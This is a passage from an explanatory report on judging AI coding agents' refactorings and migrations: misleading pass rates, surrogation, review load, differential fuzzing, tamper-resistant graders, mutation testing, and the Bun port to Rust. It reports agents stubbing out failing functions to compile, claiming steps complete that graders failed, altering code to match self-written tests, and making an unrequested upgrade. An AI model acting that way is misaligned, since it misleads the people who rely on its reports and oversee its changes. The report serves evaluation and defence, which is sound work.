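Borg and colleagues' results show the same reversal. Among refactorings of less healthy code that passed their tests, Gemma raised the CodeHealth score in 67% and Qwen in 47%. As a share of all attempts, Qwen was ahead, with 34% against 27%. Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-20b both raised the score in 82% of the refactorings that passed, but this amounted to 69% of all attempts for Sonnet 4.5 and 44% for gpt-oss-20b.

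Dristi and Dwyer's fuzzer found no difference in 74% of the refactorings they compared, which is only 60% of those they requested.

Researchers can also filter tasks before the first attempt by keeping only projects that build or have many tests. Liang and colleagues chose not to pool pass rates from different studies into one overall effect, because the rates were based on different tasks and totals. Evaluators can avoid most of the confusion by reporting how many tasks they started with and how many dropped out at each step. They can reasonably exclude a task if the test environment was at fault, provided they apply the same rule to every tool. These steps don't help if the measure itself is poor. For example, compile rates ranked two of FreshBrew's agents in the wrong order.

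### Developers and the single change

A developer usually has a single change that compiles, and she needs to know how often such changes are wrong. The filtered rate that misleads an evaluator may be the one she needs. Of the programs that compile, 25% are wrong for tool A and 30% for tool B, so tool A is safer if she can easily discard failed attempts, but tool B is better if she needs as many of the 100 refactorings as possible.

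For short Python exercises, the experiment by Dristi and Dwyer suggests that at least 7% of the refactorings that pass their tests are wrong. The chance of error varies widely between individual changes, and the number of attempts is one clue to it. In the invented example with easy and hard tasks, a change that passes at the first attempt is right 92% of the time, compared with 60% at the second and 28% at the third. The finished change looks the same in each case, so the developer has to find the number of attempts in the agent's log.

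She also has to consider how much harm a fault would do. A 7% chance of error may be fine for a script that draws a chart once, but probably not for the invoice program, where a wrong total may go out to thousands of customers before anyone notices.

### When people take the measure for the goal

A measure can mislead people even when nobody cheats. Surrogation is the tendency to treat a measure as the thing it stands for, as when a manager who wants satisfied customers starts to think of the survey score as satisfaction itself. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) introduced the term in *Lost in Translation* and ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. Managers were more prone to it when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when their pay depended on several.

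Black, Meservy, Tayler and Williams later found that surrogation can occur when managers receive a measure without any pay tied to it. These experiments concerned business strategy, so applying them to software is an inference. But the confusion over Leonhardt's 34 components marked SUCCESS looks similar, and he wasn't offered a bonus for them either.

A measure's meaning can also change without anyone gaming it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3.

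This is a setting where one would expect developers to inflate the count, so He and colleagues looked for signs of it in four ways:

- Output barely changed when the company announced the target. It rose as each developer began to use AI and gained experience with it.
- Pull requests got bigger, from a median of 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting work up would have made them smaller.
- Features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, so routine changes don't explain the increase.
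- Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

That is fairly good evidence against gaming, although the researchers note that it doesn't show what the extra code was worth. Code review did change. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

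Before the mandate, most merged pull requests had been reviewed by a colleague. Review then became less common, but two years of growth in the merge count would not show that. Based on the published shares, the number of pull requests without any human review grew roughly ninefold.

The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But reverts miss many defects, and fewer human reviewers may notice fewer reasons to revert. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but it is unclear from the data whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones. The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets. The change in review is documented, but the size of AI's effect on output is uncertain because the study had no randomised comparison.

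### When simple measures are enough

A successful build can be sufficient when the compiler would catch every mistake the edit could introduce. Suppose a programmer renames a private function in a Java program to a name that isn't in use anywhere, and no code or configuration file looks the function up by its name as text. Any call that still uses the old name then fails to compile, so a successful build shows that the rename is complete. In the formula for repeated attempts, w is zero, so an agent can retry many times without doing harm as long as it only renames.

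An argument that successful compilation shows a mechanical edit is correct has to cover every way the edit could go wrong. Eclipse's mistake with `super.k()` came from a mechanical edit, and the result compiled. In Python, a program starting successfully isn't enough to verify even a rename, as Rope's renaming of `__lt__` showed.

File counts are useful for planning when no reward depends on them. A team that wants to remove an outdated function can count the files that still call it. When the count reaches zero, the function is safe to delete unless some code still looks it up by name. A reviewer can also use a file count to see how much there is to read. But the count is a poor guide to the time remaining if the team did the easy files first. And since people can mistake a measure for the goal it stands for (surrogation) even without a reward, it helps to label the number with what it counts,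 such as "files that no longer call the old function".

The table summarises the conditions, including those that arise from reporting and from human habits.

| Condition | Measures most affected | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scored party can alter the measure | Tests, builds, file counts, structural scores | Strong that it happens, from experiments and real migrations. The rates come from older models and impossible tasks. |
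| Attempts repeat until one passes | Tests, builds | Strong. The arithmetic is simple, and experiments on short functions agree with it. |
| Checks are blind where the change is risky | Tests, line coverage, builds | Strong that large gaps exist. The rates come from changes chosen for incomplete coverage. |
| Checks derive from the changed code | Tests, line coverage | Moderate. The main study used three projects, artificial faults and one small model. |
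| The code is hard to change safely | Tests, builds | Moderate for mid-sized models on short programs, and unclear for stronger ones. |
| Reports leave out failed attempts | Any success rate | Certain as arithmetic, and visible in published results. |
| People take the measure for the goal | Any number that people see regularly | Moderate for managers in experiments, and indirect for software. |
| Output grows faster than review | Merged changes, file counts | Detailed, but from a single company. |

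## Which checks come closer to behaviour, and what do they cost?

An evaluator who doesn't trust a passing build or test suite can compare the new program with the old one directly, prevent the agent from accessing the tests, or insert faults to see whether the tests detect them. These checks take more work than compiling the code, and an agent can start optimising for any of them once its reward depends on the result.

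### Comparing both versions on generated inputs

Differential fuzzing needs a generator that produces valid inputs, and people usually have to write or check one for each program. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *DIFUZZI*, present a tool that automates this step for Python and Java:

1. A language model reads the old program and at least one example input, then writes a generator that turns random bytes into inputs.
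2. The tool checks that the generator compiles, that it handles 100 random byte sequences without an error, and that the old program accepts the results. If a check fails, the model sees the errors and repairs the generator. The tool gives up after three attempts.
3. A fuzzer runs both programs on the same inputs and looks for inputs that reach new parts of either one. By default it stops after 1,000 different inputs or 60 seconds.
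4. The tool reports the share of inputs on which both programs gave the same output or both failed.

Dristi and Dwyer tested DIFUZZI on 500 pairs of programs. In half of the pairs, one program was a copy of the other with a single planted edit. In the other half, a person or a language model had written the second program independently. Among the pairs that the benchmarks' own tests showed to differ, DIFUZZI found a difference in every pair with a planted edit and in 92% of the independently written pairs. Kimi K2.5, the best of three language models that judged the code by reading it, found a difference in 82% of those independently written pairs.

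The tool compares only return values and printed output, so it misses a changed file or an e-mail that the new program no longer sends. It also hardly tests error handling, because the second step favours inputs that the old program accepts. Only 8 of the 459,000 generated inputs made a reference program fail. Dristi and Dwyer present this as a sign of good generators, which is fair for programming exercises. But a refactored invoice program that stopped rejecting a price of "abc" could still get a perfect score.

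The generator can also miss the lost cent. If the example invoice has whole-cent prices, the model may write a generator that produces only whole-cent prices, and both versions then produce the same results on all 1,000 invoices. Coverage doesn't reveal the gap, because the first invoice already runs every line. Somebody who knows the shop's prices has to read the generator.

If 1,000 randomly drawn inputs all agree, we can put a rough limit on the share p of inputs that would differ:

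```
(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05   gives   p ≈ 0.003
```

With 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of inputs from that generator would show a difference. This figure is only approximate for DIFUZZI's results because its fuzzer chooses inputs for coverage rather than purely at random. It also applies only to the generator's invoices, not to customers' invoices.

Running the comparison takes a minute or less per pair once the model has written the generator. An agent that sees the differing inputs can add a special case for each one, so the final comparison should use new inputs. A wrong total on one invoice in a hundred is a serious fault, but a similarity score of 0.99 can make the work look nearly finished.

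### Replaying recorded behaviour

A team can also save requests to the old program and its responses, send the same requests to the new program, and compare the responses. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) does this in a benchmark where agents take one codebase through 5 to 15 dependent steps. In one task, an agent upgrades a web application through successive versions of the Rails framework. The grader replays the original application's behaviour, including its web responses, maintenance commands and e-mails, and changes the expected result only where the instructions document a change.

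In another migration, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a Java library without being asked, and two web requests then went to the wrong place. In a different run, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, found the difference and reversed the upgrade.

Recordings of real use include inputs that nobody would think to generate, but a recording made in March contains no year-end accounts. The team also has to remove personal data, hold clocks and random identifiers constant so that harmless differences don't hide real ones, and prevent replayed orders from charging customers twice. It usually prevents double charges by replacing the payment service with a stand-in, which leaves the connection to the real service untested. GitLab's new system matched the old one for days before the switch, but a connecting component still failed afterwards.

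An agent that can read the recordings could hard-code the recorded responses, so some recordings should be hidden from it. The people running a migration may also be tempted to keep adding to the list of accepted differences until the comparison passes, so the report should include the length of that list.

### Graders that the agent cannot reach

Hiding the tests isn't enough if the agent can change the score in some other way. Zeng and colleagues designed their graders on the assumption that an agent's code may try to interfere with them:

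- The grader copies the agent's source code to a separate environment and builds the program again, ignoring any finished program that the agent left behind.
- The agent's code runs under an account that can't change the score or read the expected outputs, and the grader stops the agent's processes before it calculates the score.
- A step gets no credit if the build fails, if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares, or if grading takes too long.
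- The grader asks the running program which version of Rails it uses instead of reading a settings file. It also collects warnings about outdated functions inside the program, where the settings can't switch them off.
- Because official test suites are public, the graders for version upgrades also use altered tests whose answers the agent has never seen.
- Each new requirement has tests that the previous version fails, so an agent earns nothing by leaving the code alone.

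The test count, like FreshBrew's coverage guard, is meant to catch an agent that skips tests. Zeng and colleagues also attacked their own graders and added a defence against each attack that worked.

Hidden tests mattered in a task to build a layout engine for web pages. Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but incorrectly sized "floats", which are boxes that text flows around. Two public tests covered float layout, compared with 22 hidden tests. An agent's own report is not a substitute for such tests. When agents reported a step as complete without naming a shortcoming, the grader failed it 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. The failure rate for steps reported this way was 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 82% for Grok 4.7.

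These checks mainly require expert time. Every step in the benchmark has its own grader and reference solution, and experienced engineers reviewed each task twice. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that some graders may still miss a fault or reject correct work. Hidden tests also become less useful if a team tells the agent after every attempt which one failed, because the agent soon starts working towards those tests as well.

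### Planting faults to test the tests

Charoosaei and colleagues used mutation testing to measure how well the tests in three Python projects detect faults. They planted small faults in the code and checked whether any test failed. If every test passes despite a planted fault, the tests can't detect that fault.

```
mutation score = planted faults that some test catches
                 / planted faults that change behaviour
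```

In the invoice program, the tool might delete the call to `round_to_cents`. If the tests use only whole-cent prices, they still pass, and the programmer learns that no test checks rounding.

The denominator is hard to determine because someone has to identify the edits that don't change behaviour. The tests can also take a long time to run: testing 500 faults with a ten-minute suite takes 83 hours on one machine, although running only the tests that reach the edited line shortens this a lot.

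A good mutation score doesn't guarantee that the tests will catch the faults an agent introduces, because planted faults are usually small, single edits. In Dristi and Dwyer's experiment, language models recognised 95% to 100% of the planted edits that changed behaviour, but only 51% to 82% of the independently written programs that behaved differently. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that the models had learned common patterns of planted edits. Test suites don't learn such patterns, so the result only partly applies to them.

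An agent rewarded for its mutation score could write tests that require every intermediate value to stay the same. These tests would catch nearly every planted fault, but they would fail after almost any correct refactoring.

### Proving equivalence

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose that every price p on an invoice is a whole number of cents. Rounding then leaves each price unchanged, and it leaves their sum unchanged too:

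```
old total = sum(round_to_cents(p)) = sum(p)
new total = round_to_cents(sum(p)) = sum(p)
```

The two versions therefore agree on every such invoice, however long. Tools for larger programs are much more restricted. One, for example, proves that a Rust function is equivalent to the original after part of it is moved into a helper. A team may have to limit itself to edits the tool can handle, or pay specialists to write the proof.

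A proof covers only the cases its assumptions allow. This one assumes exact decimal arithmetic, so it wouldn't cover a program that stores prices as binary fractions. An agent that has to deliver a proof can also add an assumption that makes the proof work, which here would be "all prices are whole cents". A proof checker can check the steps, but the reviewer has to compare the assumptions with the prices the shop really charges.

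### Independent review and staged release

A reviewer who didn't write the change can find faults in code that no test runs, and can ask why a check has disappeared. But at 500 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to read a million changed lines. AI reviewers are faster but may share the author's blind spots, a risk in the 189-file change without an oracle, where the same model wrote and audited the code. One way to measure any reviewer is to plant a few faults in the change and count how many the reviewer finds. If approval becomes the goal, authors learn to write what reviewers accept, for example by adding reassuring comments.

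In a staged release, a small group of users gets the new version first, and the team can switch them back if something goes wrong. Real use covers combinations that nobody tested. Suppose a shop sends 1% of its million daily invoices through the new program, and a fault affects one invoice in 10,000. The fault then occurs about once a day, instead of the hundred times a day it would in a full release. Somebody still has to notice it, and few customers will report an invoice that is a cent too low. If the team judges the release by the number of reported errors, a program that hides its errors will look like an improvement. The first users are also exposed to any faults that earlier checks missed.

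### The Bun port, stage by stage

Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser and also installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Jarred Sumner created it in Zig, where programmers manage memory by hand, and memory errors had caused many leaks and some crashes. In May 2026, he used AI agents to port it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives figures for every stage. Sumner works for Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025, and a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 did much of the porting.

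Sumner wanted a mechanical translation that changed behaviour as little as possible. He first spent about three hours with the model working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. A separate document set out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. After a trial with three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files, which Gergely says took about two days. The file count had then reached 100%, but Sumner writes that "absolutely none of it worked yet."

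The next stage began with about 16,000 compiler errors. When told to make everything compile, the agents replaced failing functions with stubs, much like the agent in the invented repair loop. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that the stubs and long comments stopped within a few hours.

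Removing the errors took about half a day but didn't yet produce a program, because the agents used `cargo check`, which checks Rust code without building it. When they tried to build Bun, linking the compiled parts failed. After they fixed that, Bun crashed on startup.

Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Debian Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests in 4,174 files and makes about 1.4 million comparisons. In the first run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed, and after another day and a half everything passed on Linux. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, 11 days after work on it began, once the tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He had checked by hand that the tests were running, and he reports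 that nobody skipped or deleted any.

Not every failure was a fault in the port. One test required an error for a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version used less memory per level and read the file successfully. In such a case, either the test or the program has to change. Sumner doesn't report how many tests the agents edited.

Two agents reviewed each change. They saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. They found faults in code that compiled. In one case, Bun called a C library to close a channel to another program. The library finishes closing the channel slightly later, but Rust freed the memory immediately, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. Rust is supposed to prevent this kind of fault, but its compiler can't check what a C library does with the memory it receives.

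The work before the merge cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner doesn't separate the cost of writing from the cost of checking, but checking must have been a large part. To fix compiler errors, the agents worked in groups of four, in which one wrote fixes, two reviewed them and one applied the corrections. The $165,000 excludes later checks, including 11 rounds of security review and continuous fuzzing of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. The fuzzer has run the parsers 100 billion times and led to around 15 proposed fixes.

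### What got through

By July, the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In Zig, a statement inside an `assert` call always runs. The agents translated one such call into Rust's `debug_assert!`, which the compiler leaves out of the release builds that users receive. The omitted statement tracked files for live reloading, which broke in some projects. Live reloading still worked in debug builds, where a developer would normally look first.

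In another case, a placeholder value of 64 left in the port reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. A test with a few thousand files would pass on both versions.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, objects to Sumner's trust in the tests. He asks why a suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million new lines. He also disputes Sumner's claim that Bun's team was already fuzzing the Zig version around the clock, because the team had told him on calls that it wasn't fuzzing anything. The two accounts may refer to different times, and neither man offers records that would settle the question.

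Kelley's main argument is sound. Tests that missed old faults in part of a program can miss new ones there too, and the 19 regressions show that this happened. But he is wrong to call the code unreviewed, since agents reviewed all of it and Sumner read much of it alongside the original. Sumner also writes that a change of this size couldn't avoid all regressions. Kelley has an interest in the matter because he leads the language that Bun abandoned.

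Later reports from outside the company support parts of Sumner's account. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude Code had used the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026) reports in *9 posts tagged “bun”* that he inspected his own copy of Claude Code in July and found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust source files. This confirms that the port was in use well before its stable release, but doesn't show how well it worked.

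Prisma, which runs customers' applications on Bun, compared the Zig and Rust versions on problems it had met in its own service. One test read the same stored file repeatedly. The Zig version exceeded a memory limit of 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, and in a longer run the system eventually shut it down. The Rust version stayed near 118 MiB through 4,096 rounds. With the Rust version, database connections also recovered after a pause, whereas the Zig version had got stuck. Prisma then launched its public beta on the preview release of the Rust version.

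This is good evidence that the port fixed those two problems. But Prisma chose the tests because the old version failed them, so they could hardly reveal anything that had got worse. Prisma doesn't claim more than this, and writes that the translated code still needs review.

Nobody outside the team has published a count of the faults the port introduced. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), an unofficial digest of code changes, lists fixes for 36 security problems in the week of the merge without separating old ones from new. The first stable release in Rust followed on 20 August. Its announcement, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), claims over 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) reported 202 more. These totals include ordinary bugs and missing features, so they don't show how many faults came from the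 port.

### Building a judge, or managing without one

Drawing on the Bun port and other migrations by its staff, Anthropic (2026) recommends starting with a judge that can test the old and new code on equal terms. A team should first separate the tests that call internal functions, which may not exist in the new version, from those that use the program from outside. It then rewrites the outside tests to run against both programs and has agents check that the rewriting didn't weaken them. Finally, the team checks that the judge passes the original program and fails deliberately broken code, which is mutation testing on a small scale.

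Anthropic also recommends that a script count a file as done once its translation exists on disk. This works for scheduling because the script can resume after an interruption. But if the file count had been used to report progress, it would have shown the translation of Bun as finished before Bun could start.

Many projects have no test suite that works on both the old and new versions. Mike Krieger, who also works for Anthropic, had this problem when he moved a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. He had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results. Claude then designed a larger set of tests, which ran for four nights and found smaller problems that the scenarios had missed. A final check compared every command's output with the original's.

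Seven scenarios alone would be weak evidence, since so few would usually miss a rare fault. The method is still sound because the old program supplies the expected results, even though a model chooses the inputs. If a model also decides the expected results, it can confirm its own misunderstanding. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, Qwen 3.8 Max swapped two arguments in an e-mail command to match a test it had written itself, although the official standard was in its workspace.

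If the old program no longer runs, its saved outputs may still be available. A shop with five years of stored invoices can recalculate them all with the new program and compare the totals, which checks rounding much better than the tests most people would write. This method covers only results that somebody saved, and some of them may come from earlier versions of the program.

A team can also use metamorphic testing, which checks relations that should hold between outputs. Suppose the accountant confirms that splitting an invoice in two must never change the total. For two items at 0.335, the old program gives 0.68 whether they are on one invoice or two. The new program gives 0.67 on one invoice but 0.68 on two, so the team can detect the fault without knowing the correct total. Similarly, an agent in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark compared debugging information in two formats for the same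 programs, which exposes an error that another agent had left in place.

These checks require someone to know the right relation, and many incorrect programs also satisfy it. If nobody knows one either, the team can only review the code, make small changes and release them in reversible stages, or leave the old program alone.

### A sample report

Sumner's figures count source files, compiler errors, test files and regressions. Each is informative, but readers can't combine them into the share of Bun that behaved as before at a given stage. A report can avoid this problem by using one unit and one total throughout.

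The example below is an invented migration of a shop's 400-component program. Each row includes only the components that passed every check above it, so from the second row on, the last three numbers add up to the "passed" figure in the previous row.

| Stage | Share of all 400 | Passed | Failed | Not checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In scope | 100% | 400 | | |
| Attempted, and a new version exists | 97% | 388 | 0 | 12 |
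| Compiles, with no new stubs or silenced errors | 90% | 360 | 28 | 0 |
| Passes the original tests, all of which ran | 83% | 332 | 16 | 12 |
| Passes tests that the agent never saw | 80% | 320 | 12 | 0 |
| Matches the old program on replayed and generated inputs | 74% | 296 | 8 | 16 |
| Accepted by an independent reviewer | 73% | 292 | 4 | 0 |
| In use for 30 days with no known change in behaviour | 68% | 272 | 2 | 18 |

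A team could truthfully report this migration as 97%, 90% or 83% complete. The share with verified behaviour is 74%, where "verified" means only that the two versions behaved the same on the inputs someone tested.

The last column separates missing evidence from failure. For instance, twelve components had no original tests, and 16 couldn't be compared because they send payments. These components may work correctly, so they stay in the total. The team can count them as passed once someone finds a way to check them.

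A few notes should accompany the table:

- which inputs the comparison used, and which differences the team accepted
- how many original tests somebody edited, and why
- how many components passed at the first attempt, since later passes are weaker evidence
- which failures came from the test environment
- what the checks cost in machine time and in people's hours

The team should also write down the list of 400 components before work starts. Otherwise somebody can raise every percentage by splitting easy components or moving hard ones out of scope.
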